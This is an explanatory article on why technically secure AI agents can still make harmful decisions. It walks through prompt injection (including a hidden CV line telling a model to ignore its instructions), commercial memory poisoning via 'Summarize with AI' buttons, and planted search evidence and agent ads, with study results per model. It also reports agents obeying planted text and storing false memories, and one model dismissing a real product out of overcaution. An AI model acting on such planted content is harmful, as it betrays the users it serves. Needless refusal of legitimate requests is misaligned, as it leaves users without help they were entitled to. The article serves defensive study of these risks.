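# How a technically secure AI agent can still make harmful decisions

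## What security checks test and what an agent's decisions depend on

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. It can issue a refund, edit a file, order groceries or restart a server. Organisations that connect agents to their mail, payments and databases mostly protect them as they have long protected other software, by scanning for known flaws, hiring people to try to break in, and limiting which accounts can reach what. These methods test whether an outsider can get in and whether an insider can reach more than they should, but they give little sign of whether an agent will make good decisions with the access it was properly given. An agent can therefore pass all of these checks and still pay out money its owner did not owe, or delete data its owner needed.

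### How an agent works

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, and Barath Raghavan, in Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (2025), quote a short definition from the AI company Anthropic: "Agents are models using tools in a loop." Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, go through the loop with the example of a cooking assistant. A user types a request for a healthy dinner recipe and an order for the ingredients. The model's first action is a call to a recipe-search tool, which returns a list of dishes. The surrounding software adds that list to the text the model reads next, and the model then asks the user to pick one. With the answer in hand it fetches the ingredients, checks them against an inventory of the user's pantry, and orders whatever is missing. Siu and colleagues write each step as

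a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t )

where a_t is the action at step t, f is the language model, p is the user's request, Tr_{t−1} is the record of every earlier action and what came back from it, and M_t is the agent's memory. The "~" means that the model samples its action, so the same inputs can produce different actions on different runs.

Everything to the right of the bar is the agent's context, which is all that the model reads when it chooses its next action, including instructions, documents, tool results and recalled memories. Memory is text that an agent stores in one session and reads again in later ones. The cooking assistant, for example, might store a note of the user's dietary restrictions. Retrieval means looking up documents and adding them to the context before the model answers or acts, as when a customer-service agent fetches the returns policy before it replies to a complaint.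 The model receives all of this as one run of text, whether it came from the owner, a stranger's web page or a note saved in an earlier session. Each result is also added to the context, so a mistake at one step becomes part of the evidence for the next.

The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it detects when the text contains a call to a tool, such as a payment function or a command line, and runs the call if the agent's account has permission. A permission is anything the software will let the agent do, whether or not the owner would want it done. Conventional security mostly applies at the step where the software checks whether a call is permitted.

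### What the conventional checks establish

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US standards institute NIST, describes two of these checks. In a vulnerability scan, a program identifies the operating systems and main applications on a machine and matches them against a database of known weaknesses. It finds outdated versions, missing patches, bad settings and departures from the organisation's security policy. A clean scan means that the machine shows none of the weaknesses in the database. Even for ordinary software, according to the guide, scanners raise many false alarms and miss cases where several minor weaknesses combine into a serious one. For an agent, a scan covers the server, the software libraries and the code of the tools, but it would not detect an out-of-date returns policy, because the database has no entry to match it.

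In a penetration test, people imitate real attackers and look for ways around a system's security features, usually by chaining weaknesses to gain more access than any one of them would give. According to NIST's guide, the weaknesses they typically exploit include misconfigured settings, unchecked input and wrong file permissions. In an insider scenario, the testers start with roughly the access of a standard employee and try to gain more. Success is measured mainly by the access gained, so a test can find no problems with an agent that can do harm using the access it already has. The guide's closest equivalent to fooling an agent is social engineering, such as calling a help desk in a user's name and asking for a new password, but the details are outside the guide's scope. The guide is old, and a tester today may well try to slip commands to an agent. That would uncover one kind of bad decision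 but would be unlikely to uncover the stale policy.

In an access review, managers check what each account can reach, confirm the permissions that people still need and withdraw the rest. The review establishes that somebody approved each permission, but not how the holder uses it between reviews. For human employees, organisations have long relied on training and supervision to cover that. NHIMG's *OWASP's 2026 agentic AI Top 10 reframes identity risk*, only a trade summary, points out that an agent can change its tools and timing mid-session, which a review of standing permissions cannot track.

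For a security certification, an outside auditor examines whether an organisation has the controls that a standard such as ISO 27001 requires, and whether it follows them. These include managing access and dealing with known weaknesses. The certificate covers those practices at the time of the audit, not an agent's individual decisions. Two agents on the same servers with the same accounts could get identical results from all four checks even if one had excellent judgment and the other had terrible judgment.

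### Permitted actions and endorsed actions

Let P be the set of actions that an agent's permissions allow, and let I be the set of actions that its owner would endorse if shown the facts. Working access control keeps the agent inside P. If the agent gets outside P, it has broken through a control, and conventional security has methods for finding and fixing that. The harm discussed here comes from compromised decisions, in which the agent chooses an action that is in P but not in I. The agent's permissions allow the action, but its owner would reject it if shown the facts.

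In a hypothetical case, an online shop runs a refund agent whose account may pay up to 500 dollars per refund, to the customer who placed the order. In one week, the agent pays 40 refunds of 450 dollars each to customers whose parcels had arrived intact. Every payment is under the limit, goes to a real customer and appears in the log, so the agent breaks no rule. But the shop loses 40 × 450 = 18,000 dollars on refunds that the owner would have rejected if shown the delivery records.

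The owner can close only part of the gap by shrinking P. A weekly cap of 5,000 dollars would stop the twelfth of these refunds but let through the first eleven (4,950 dollars), which would still be wrong. It would also block honest claims in a week when the shop had shipped a bad batch. The payment software applies its rules to the amount, the recipient and the account, but whether a refund is justified depends on what happened to the parcel. Two refunds can match in every field the software checks when one is inside I and the other outside it, so no rule based on those fields can separate them.

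Siu and colleagues make the same argument more generally. An instruction to delete a file with a given number may be routine tidying or sabotage, depending on who gave it and why, so they treat security as a relation between an action and its context. Their framework keeps ordinary access control, which specifies who may reach what, and adds the requirement that each action serve the task. In one of their examples, which involves no attacker, a cooking assistant reads a recipe that recommends a certain brand of pan and adds a skillet to the shopping cart. The assistant can make purchases, but the user had asked for ingredients, and nobody had told it to buy a pan.

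Nobody writes down the set I in full, and two managers in the same shop might define it differently. Whether a decision belongs to I depends on the facts, however good the reasoning behind it, so a reasonable decision can still be compromised. For example, if a customer lies well enough to fool a careful human clerk, the refund falls outside I even though the clerk did nothing foolish.

The refund agent could end up making its forty payments in at least four ways. One is manipulated context, where somebody plants text that the agent will read, perhaps in a complaint form or in the agent's memory. Text planted in memory will affect later sessions too (memory poisoning).

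Information can degrade without an attacker. The agent may retrieve a returns policy that the shop has since replaced, or the courier's data may list delivered parcels as lost. Engineers knew about this kind of failure long before AI agents existed. In *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer cite the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $328 million spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds.

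Excessive autonomy, which security specialists call "excessive agency", means the agent has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs. At the shop, it might mean that no person has to approve refunds, no matter how many the agent issues in a week.

Weak governance concerns the people around the agent. Perhaps nobody at the shop is responsible for deciding what the agent may settle by itself, or for reading the log. Or somebody reads the log but approves the payments because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. In practice, the routes combine. An outdated policy could supply the wrong reason for the first refund, the missing sign-off would let the agent repeat it, and the unread log would let the refunds continue all week.

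### Commands hidden in data, and data that tilts a judgment

Manipulated context comes in two forms. The better known is prompt injection, in which the agent reads some material and wrongly treats text in it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. Older software had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which a database ran text from a web form as a command. Programmers solved it by specifying in advance which part of a query was command and which was data. David C argues that this solution does not work for language models, because a model predicts the next piece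 of text from all the text so far and draws no inherent line between instructions and data.

Only some outside instructions are attacks. A cooking assistant, for example, should follow a recipe that calls for an oven at 350°F, even though a stranger wrote it. Siu and colleagues therefore reserve the term "indirect prompt injection" for cases where the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

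Judgment manipulation is content that gives no instruction but is written to bias the agent's assessment. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. One paper contains a sentence claiming that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field, and the agent gives it a higher score as a result. A filter that looks for commands finds none. The agent also makes no forbidden tool call, because it was always allowed to give high scores, so the bad review is within P.

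Qu and colleagues give a formal condition that such an agent would have to meet, which they call judgment integrity. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted material that the agent has to read, and J(q, d) the decision it reaches, such as a score or a ranking. Let δ be some content that an attacker adds to d. They call δ task-irrelevant if it leaves unchanged the answer that a correct reasoner would give. Then for every task-irrelevant δ,

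J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where d ⊕ δ is the material with the addition in place. For the refund agent, q is the instruction to settle a claim and d is the complaint together with the delivery record. Suppose a customer adds a paragraph about twenty years of loyal custom, and the shop's policy gives no weight to loyalty. The agent should decide exactly as it would have done without the paragraph.

A simple way to test this is to run the agent with and without the addition and compare its decisions. However, the tester must already know the right answer to tell which additions are irrelevant. Because the model samples its actions, a single pair of runs also proves little, so the tester has to check that each decision comes up equally often over many runs with and without the addition. A more basic limit is that the condition covers only whether decisions are stable, not whether they are correct.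 An agent that refuses every refund satisfies it, as does one that reads the same faulty courier data both times and reaches the same wrong answer. Judgment integrity is therefore relevant to manipulated context but much less relevant to the other three routes.

Qu and colleagues list judgment integrity alongside three other conditions: whose instructions the agent follows, where sensitive data may flow, and whether tools do only what their makers declare. They concede that judgment integrity is the least developed of the four and the hardest to enforce. They argue that a goal is worth stating before anyone can meet it, much as programmers could define a correct program long before they could prove large programs correct.

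Schneier and Raghavan, in their essay on Schneier on Security, argue that an agent can seldom avoid acting on what strangers write, because the useful information is in web pages, emails and product reviews written by outsiders. They borrow a scheme from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described a fighter pilot's decisions as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd's pilot could mostly trust his instruments, because physics limited how an enemy could falsify a radar return. An agent observes text, which an attacker can falsify freely, so the access that makes the agent useful also gives the attacker a way in. Schneier and Raghavan therefore argue that stopping models from making things up would not be enough, since an agent can read its inputs accurately and still reach a corrupted result. Stored history makes the problem worse, because a summary of a poisoned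 conversation is poisoned too, and deleting the history loses context the agent needs. They describe the choice as a trilemma, in which a designer can make an agent any two of fast, smart and secure.

The essay bases its argument on how these systems are built and offers no measurements. The argument is most convincing when the outside text is itself the evidence, as in reviewing a paper or comparing products. Narrower tasks leave more room to keep such text away from the agent. The refund agent could decide from delivery records alone, without reading the customer's message, but then it couldn't help anyone whose vase arrived broken. Schneier and Raghavan also claim that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations. One reader objected in a comment under the essay that shops and hospitals run on fallible people and are still fairly dependable. That seems right, but they rely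 on second signatures, audits and supervisors, which an agent lacks unless someone adds them.

### The dispute over the word "secure"

Many security specialists would reject the idea of a "technically secure" agent that makes compromised decisions. They regard prompt injection and excess permissions as security flaws, just like a default password. In their view, an agent with either flaw was never secure, and if it passed its checks, they were the wrong checks. OWASP, a non-profit whose rankings of software risks are widely used, publishes the main professional list of risks for applications built on language models, and this top ten supports their view. OWASP (2026) describes the latest edition as the work of hundreds of experts drawing on thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection comes first and excessive agency third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for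 LLM applications* (2026), and misinformation also has an entry. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency was sixth in the previous edition. OWASP's separate list for agents includes a remedy, "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as granting an agent only the minimum autonomy that safe, bounded tasks require.

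Much of this is right, and a company that tested its agents against OWASP's list would catch problems that a scan of the kind NIST described in 2008 would miss. But the meaning of "secure" is not settled. Under the rules of one of its bug bounty programmes, Microsoft typically pays nothing for prompt injections that affect only the attacker. That test is narrower than OWASP's, though many injections would still count. Qu and colleagues argue that no adequate definition of "secure" exists for agents. Siu and colleagues propose a definition broad enough to make the unwanted skillet a security violation.

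David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully remove the risk of prompt injection, and he advises people who build these systems to limit the damage instead. If he is right, no agent that reads outside text is secure in the widest sense, so we can't use the word in that sense to distinguish between such agents.

Here, "technically secure" means that the agent's code, configuration, identities, permissions and infrastructure would pass conventional security checks, and that nobody gained access the system's owner had not granted. It does not mean that the agent was safe to deploy. Readers who define security more broadly can substitute "passed its checks", though some of the harm may not count as a security failure under their definition either. For example, a refund agent that applies last year's policy exactly as written can make wrong decisions without obeying an intruder,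 exceeding a sensible spending limit or holding a permission it does not need.

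## Companies planting instructions in AI assistants' memory

Anyone who plants a note in an AI assistant's memory gains some influence over its answers weeks later. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying to do this to promote themselves. Its security researchers called this commercial form of memory poisoning "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

### From a button to a stored note

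Some websites have a button labelled "Summarize with AI" that links to an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude. The link's address contains text, and when the user clicks, the assistant opens with that text already filled in, as if the user had typed it. The text only needs to ask for a summary of the page, but the companies in Microsoft's report also told the assistant to remember them as a trusted source or to recommend them first. The user gets the summary and may never notice the added instruction. If the assistant complies, it saves a note in its memory.

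Microsoft demonstrated the sequence with an invented website called ProductivityHub, whose button sent the assistant a request to remember the site as the best source of productivity advice. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes a screenshot of the resulting memory, in which the assistant recorded the site as the user's preferred source on the subject, even though the request came from the website.

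None of this requires a software flaw. Memory and links that fill in text are normal features of most major assistants. The assistant has permission to save notes, and the user clicked the button. A vulnerability scan would find nothing wrong, because every component works as its makers intended. But the user only wanted a summary, so saving the note is a compromised decision. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) classifies memory poisoning as an attack by insiders, who can already alter the agent's memory directly. The companies didn't need that access, because the assistant wrote the note for them.

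### What Microsoft counted

The researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 distinct prompts of this kind. The prompts came from 31 companies, one of them a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance, legal services and recipe sites. One prompt was an instruction to treat a financial blog as the go-to source on cryptocurrency and finance. Another presented a health service as a source of expertise for future reference. The most aggressive ones were meant to store whole paragraphs of sales copy.

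According to Microsoft, every case involved a real business, and none involved hackers or scammers. A company could plant instructions by installing a website plugin, and the makers of such tools advertised them as a way to get cited more often in AI answers. Marketing departments may have seen this as the next step after search engine optimisation. Microsoft compares it to manipulated search results and to adware, which also persists and promotes a brand without the user's clear consent. Unlike a search ranking, which competitors can check and complain about, a personal assistant's stored memory can be checked only by its user.

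These figures count attempts and don't measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether anyone made a different decision as a result. The sample would also miss any button whose link nobody emailed, so there may well be far more than 31 such companies. In Microsoft's main example of harm, which is hypothetical, a chief financial officer who has forgotten clicking a button weeks earlier asks an assistant to compare cloud suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends a fictitious company called Relecloud, and the officer commits millions to a contract. Microsoft adds that "This isn't a thought experiment", but it had observed attempts to plant such notes, not contracts signed because of them.

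Microsoft also says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviours reported earlier. The company has competing commercial interests, since it sells the security product it recommends for finding these links and makes Copilot, one of the assistants they target.

### How often a planted memory changes an answer

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models to measure what Microsoft could not. They took 700 ordinary documents, such as news articles and legal filings, and added to each a passage meant to make the assistant save a false memory. In 500 cases, the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, such as liking a certain brand. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as always sending backups to a particular address. The attacker had no direct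 access to the memory store and took no part in later conversations.

The attack has to get through three stages, so its overall success rate is a product:

success = w × r × u

Here w is the share of attempts in which the assistant writes the false memory, r is the share of written memories that the software retrieves in a later conversation, and u is the share of retrieved memories that influence the answer. Pulipaka and colleagues followed memories through all three stages on five of the models. For memories about preferences, beliefs and personal details, when the later conversation was on a related subject, they found:

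| Model | Written (w) | Retrieved (r) | Used (u) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 96% | 46% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 95% | 61% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 88% | 83% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 97% | 83% | 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99% | 95% | 73% | 69% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least likely to save the false memory, but once it retrieved the memory, it used it about as often as any other model. This suggests that a model's caution about saving memories may not extend to using the ones it has already saved.

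When the later conversation was about an unrelated subject, the overall rate fell to between 0% and 1%. In these tests, a second model selected the relevant memories. Some products instead show the assistant every stored memory each time, and with that setup the rate on unrelated subjects was still at most 5%. A note praising a cloud supplier could therefore affect many later conversations about cloud services, but would rarely affect conversations about unrelated subjects.

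For memories about actions, the success rate on related tasks was between 60% and 66% for four of the models. It was 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost always refused to save these memories.

These percentages can't be applied directly to the buttons, because Pulipaka and colleagues delivered their text inside documents and used an automated search to find wording that worked. When they tried a cruder method, a fake user review at the end of the document, the two GPT models saved the preference-type memories less than 5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek still saved them in 62% to 79% of cases. The companies' prompts were crude too, but they arrived in the user's own message, which an assistant has more reason to obey. Pulipaka and colleagues also took attacks that had already worked and tried them on live websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved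 the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. Because the attacks were preselected, this is good evidence that the problem exists in real products, but not of how common it is.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found that the effect almost disappeared when the agent's memory already held legitimate entries. Their agent answered questions from hospital records, and all staff shared its memory. An attacker with an ordinary account planted false notes that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number, and the researchers then asked about the first patient's last stay in intensive care. When the memory was otherwise empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to about 7% and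 0%. Correct entries could displace false ones because the software retrieved only the three closest memories, and they also gave the model a pattern to follow.

This is encouraging, but the experiment involved one pair of patients, one question and two small, old models. In the larger experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues, existing memories mostly made little difference to whether the assistant saved the false one. The two results are compatible, because Pulipaka and colleagues made that comparison when the memory was being saved, while Sunil and colleagues gave the agent correct information about the subject of the attacker's lie. If a user has never discussed cloud suppliers with an assistant, its memory will contain no such information from the user to contradict a company's note.

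### Why a planted memory is hard to trace

After a one-off prompt injection, the planted text and the bad action are usually in the record of the same session, so an investigator can trace the action back to the text. A planted memory may lead to a bad action weeks later, in a different conversation. The finance officer's request for a comparison of cloud suppliers and the assistant's reply would both look normal. The company's original text would be in the address of a link the officer had clicked once and forgotten.

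The note left in memory probably won't look like an attack. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) points out that poisoned memories usually take the form of a fact or a preference that the agent later uses to decide what to do, so a filter that looks for commands in the memory store would miss many of them. The Decoder describes a screenshot of Copilot's settings with an example entry recording that the user thinks Microsoft is the best company. The entry doesn't show whether the user ever said so.

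The software that writes memories can also remove signs of doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two products that condense conversations into stored facts. One stored as fact that Alice had administrator clearance, based on a passing remark that a user had mentioned her promotion. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports that an agent's routine saving put social media content it had read in the background into long-term memory, without anyone asking it to.

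A model may detect a planted instruction without telling the user. Pulipaka and colleagues give examples in which GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 recognised the instruction in their internal reasoning, declined to save it, and answered normally without a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often told the user what it had found. The silent refusals prevented the immediate harm but gave the user no reason to distrust the document or check for earlier attempts that had succeeded.

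Testing the assistant before release won't reveal the problem either, because the false information is in the memory it keeps for one user. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly without planted memories, but planted memories moved 55% to 67% of their responses towards the attacker's target. An investigator who suspects a particular note can delete it, ask the question again several times and compare the answers, but finding a reason to suspect the note is harder.

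### Remedies

Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's stored memories, delete any they don't recognise and clear the memory from time to time. This takes little effort and would probably catch a planted memory full of sales copy, but it would be less likely to catch one that gives a plausible website as a preferred source. Users also have to know that the stored memories exist, and Microsoft says they may not know how to check. Pulipaka and colleagues did not test whether this kind of review works.

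Source labels would let a person reading the list see that a "preference" came from a link on a company's blog, but they seem to help the model much less. Kwon gave agents the false statement about Alice's clearance and asked them to decide on access requests. Attributing the statement to a user made little or no difference for four of five models. In a separate test with one of the memory products, agents wrongly granted 72% of requests when the memory had no label, and between 28% and 52% when it had an "unverified" tag. A stronger instruction to distrust the memory stopped the wrong approvals, but the agents then escalated every request to a person, including those where the memory was correct. Kwon's scenarios were small and artificial, and they tested access control rather than shopping advice. Still, they give little reason to expect that a model will trust a claim less just because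 a label identifies its source.

*MEMORY Wins All* (2026) notes that a planted memory affects answers for as long as it is stored, so making memories expire sooner limits the damage. Expiry would also help with information that was once true but has gone out of date. When Alice had been an administrator but had lost the role in a session the agent never saw, both of Kwon's products kept the old fact, and the agent wrongly granted about 70% of requests. But expiry deletes useful memories too, and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and recalling memories freely helps agents with long tasks and also exposes them to poisoning. A 30-day limit would not have protected the finance officer if the purchase came three weeks after the click.

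User confirmation is a better defense against the button because it comes before anything enters the memory. Someone who asked for a summary and then saw a request to store a company as a trusted source would have a good chance of noticing that something was wrong. The protection depends largely on whether the software enforces the confirmation or the model is only told to ask for it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the weaker version by instructing models not to save anything from a document unless the user confirmed it. GPT-5.4 still saved 97% of the preference-type memories, compared with 99% without the instruction. A more carefully developed instruction reduced this to zero on GPT-5.4, but an attack adapted to that instruction succeeded 65% of the time on Kimi K2.6.

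That instruction also limited the model to saving a memory only when the user's own typed message asked for it. The button puts its request in that message, so the rule would allow it. The software would need to hold the note until the user approved it, showing its exact wording and that the request came from a link. This would have to happen for routine saves as well as explicit ones, and people who see such prompts many times a day may start to approve them without reading.

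For expensive decisions, Kwon's results instead favour not relying on a single memory. All three models Kwon tested made the right decision every time when they could also consult a staff directory, even though the memory was still false. The directory was accurate by design, so the result doesn't cover cases where the second source is also wrong. The finance officer could similarly repeat the question with the assistant's memory switched off and get quotes from several suppliers before signing.

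## Web content that sways search and shopping agents without giving orders

A company has to get an assistant to save a note to gain a place in its memory, but influencing a single purchase doesn't require this. If an agent comparing products counts a false claim on a web page as evidence, it may choose the wrong product even though the page contains no command for a filter to find.

### How one claim reverses a choice

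Suppose a café owner asks an agent to buy a coffee grinder for up to $700. The agent finds two candidates and scores each out of ten on price, quality and reliability. The owner cares most about reliability, so it gets a weight of 0.4, while price and quality get 0.3 each.

| | Price (0.3) | Quality (0.3) | Reliability (0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grinder A | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Grinder B | 9 | 7 | 5 | 6.8 |

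Grinder A leads by 0.6 points. Then the agent reads a false report that repair shops hardly ever see grinder B, and it raises B's reliability from 5 to 7. B's total becomes 6.8 + 0.4 × 2 = 7.6, and the agent buys B. In general, a false claim that raises one score by Δ reverses the ranking when

w × Δ > gap

where w is the weight of that score and the gap is the leader's advantage. Here any rise of more than 1.5 points in B's reliability is enough. The closer the two products are, the less a claim has to achieve.

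The same reversal can happen without any praise for B. A false warning that lowers A's reliability from 8 to 6 gives A a total of 6.6, which is below B's 6.8. A stranger's comment might also convince the agent that a small café should care mostly about the purchase price, changing the weights to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The same six scores then give A 7.0 and B 7.6.

In all three versions the purchase is a compromised decision, because it is based on a false claim or on a stranger's idea of the owner's priorities. Language models don't usually keep a score sheet like this one, but three experiments from 2026 roughly match the three versions. One planted false evidence for a product, one planted a warning that counted against its rivals, and one changed how the model weighed the facts without changing the facts themselves.

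### False evidence in search results

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models as search agents, which search the web, read the results and write a recommendation. The 44 tasks were questions about health, finance, law and consumer software, such as which supplements help with type 2 diabetes. For each task, the researchers invented a product or service and a false claim in its favour. The agents searched a stored copy of real Google results. The researchers replaced either the top result or the top three in this copy and published nothing on the open web.

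Every model also did every task with the original results. After the researchers corrected one labelling error, no model had recommended the invented product in any of these 572 clean runs, so any recommendation in the other runs came from the planted material. An answer counted as a success for the attacker if it presented the product as an option worth using, even if it also advised consulting a doctor.

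| Planted material | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to recommend the product | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence for the product | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False claim in the search summary only | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One source with false authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent sources that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| One authority and two sources that cite it | 37.2% | 65.9% |

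The attacks in the top two rows hid text in the same places on the same pages and differed only in whether the text was a command or a claim. Gemini 3 Flash followed the command in one of 44 tasks but accepted the claim in eight. Developers have trained models to refuse hidden commands, and that training seems to have worked here. A filter for commands protects a search agent against the attack that succeeded least often.

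Across all six conditions, the success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of sources shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The rate was 39% with one source, 55% with two different sources that agreed, and 77% with three. Repeating the same source or changing its position in the results made almost no difference. The agent was following a sensible rule, since agreement between independent sources is a good reason to believe something, but it wrongly treated three pages from one author as independent.

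These rates leave out answers that moved only partway towards the attacker's claim. Among the failed attempts with one authority and two citing sources, 15% still shifted the answer noticeably in that direction. In the café example, the agent might buy grinder A but tell the owner that B is just as reliable.

The models with low rates achieved them in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the planted pages looked coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched little and seems to have relied on what it already knew, which is a weaker protection when the subject is new. Another test covered "skills", add-on packages for AI agents, on a platform called OpenClaw. After reading three false pages that agreed, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented skill in all ten scenarios and supplied the command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected all ten, but an agent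 that distrusts everything unfamiliar is also no help to someone who needs a new product. When nobody had planted anything, the model still failed to give a useful answer in all ten scenarios, and in eight of them it denied that OpenClaw, or a way of doing the task with an OpenClaw skill, was real or safe.

The study's main defence was a set of written instructions, based on OWASP's guidance, that told the agent to rank sources by strength of evidence, require two or three independent sources and treat web content as possibly hostile. The overall attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7. On Gemini, the instructions completely stopped attacks that used hidden false evidence but did not reduce the success rate of a false authority cited by two other sources (65.9% before, 68.2% after). Requiring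 several sources offers little protection when the attacker has supplied them. Running the models inside OpenClaw's standard setup helped two of them, but on Gemini it raised the success rate of a single false authority from 27.3% to 59.1%.

All these figures assume that the planted page has already reached the top of the search results. The risk to a real user is the success rate multiplied by the chance that the page ranks that high, which the study did not measure. GPT-5.4-mini was one of the models tested, and it also wrote the planted pages and judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample of the same answers and agreed every time, so GPT-5.4-mini's low rate is unlikely to be due to bias towards itself as a judge.

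### A warning about something that does not exist

Some advertisers have started to write for agents as well as for search engines and human readers. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, tested an advertisement of this kind that follows the rules of online marketplaces. They asked models to rank sets of seven real listings, drawn from beauty products, food supplements, Android developer jobs and rental flats in Amsterdam. One listing in each set carried an extra sentence stating, truthfully, that the offer was free of a certain ingredient or condition, which the researchers had invented. A simulated web search then returned a fake academic abstract that linked this ingredient or condition to serious harm.

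If an agent believed the abstract, it had a reason to rate the other six listings lower, because their sellers hadn't mentioned the ingredient, which they had never heard of. Nobody had lied in the listing, criticised a competitor or told the agent what to do.

For comparison, each model ranked the same seven listings in the same order without the extra sentence. The main measure was how often the altered listing came in the top two, over 250 runs for each model and category. The researchers also tried the sentence with no abstract, and they tried putting the abstract in the user's own message ahead of the listings. Pooled across models, the altered listing reached the top two this often:

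| Category | Sentence alone | Abstract as search result | Abstract in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 39% | 56% | 100% |
| Supplements | 23% | 35% | 99% |
| Jobs | 40% | 50% | 93% |
| Rental flats | 41% | 46% | 71% |

For most models, adding the sentence alone made little difference compared with the unaltered lists. The abstract almost always worked when it seemed to come from the user, which fits with training that teaches models to give users' messages more weight than search results. But a real advertiser would have to work through the search results, where models differed in ways the pooled figures don't show. Both Claude models (Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5) and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved the listing up in most categories. GPT-5.4, the two Grok models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly left it where it was or moved it down. Extra reasoning gave little protection.

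The susceptible models were also among the most likely to look up the unfamiliar term. A careful assistant should check an unknown ingredient before recommending a face cream, but here checking led the agent to the false warning. The instructions in this part of the experiment were to make a safe decision, which may have encouraged searching, although the limit of one search per run would have hidden some of that searching.

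### Which models noticed

When Davidson and colleagues asked the models directly whether the abstract was real, nearly all labeled it fake in 98% to 100% of trials. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 80%. The same models rarely flagged it while ranking. Only Claude Opus 4.8 did so with any consistency, and in the search condition it identified the manipulation in just 6% to 10% of its explanations, depending on the category. The others ranged from 0% to 8%.

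Recognizing a fabrication did not always stop a model from ranking the listing higher. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 called the abstract fabricated and still moved the listing up. With beauty products, it could check the full ingredient lists, and it did so in 60% of its answers. In one of these, it established that none of the seven products contained the invented ingredient, then described the one explicit guarantee as "a meaningful reassurance". This evidence comes from explanations the models wrote alongside their rankings, which are an imperfect guide. In roughly 30% of the cases where an explanation mentioned the invented term, the listing did not move as the explanation implied.

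Telling agents to check whether an unfamiliar term is real may not be enough, because models have trouble telling new real terms from invented ones. The researchers had models rate how real various terms seemed, then calculated the chance that a model would rate a random real term above a random invented one. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.98 and 1.00 for terms that had been public for decades, but only 0.56 to 0.71 for real terms that first appeared in 2026. An agent that dismissed every term it doubted would therefore also dismiss many real new ingredients and laws.

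Some of the apparent resistance came from misunderstanding rather than good judgment. In the rental category, five of the eight models interpreted the sentence as the opposite of what was intended in 18% to 36% of their answers. They took an invented term such as "Lease Renewal Notice Addendum" to be a protection for tenants, so they considered a flat without it worse. The two GPT models mostly didn't mention the sentence, and when they did, they often treated it as clumsy writing. GPT-5.4 called one such line "confusing rather than reassuring". A clearer advertisement could sway a model that resisted because it misunderstood the original.

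The simulated search in this experiment always returned the abstract, so the results don't show how often a real agent would come across a planted page. The researchers had not tuned the abstracts for maximum effect. Anthropic has since released newer models than Claude Opus 4.8, and it is hard to guess whether the effect would be larger or smaller with them, since stronger models searched more.

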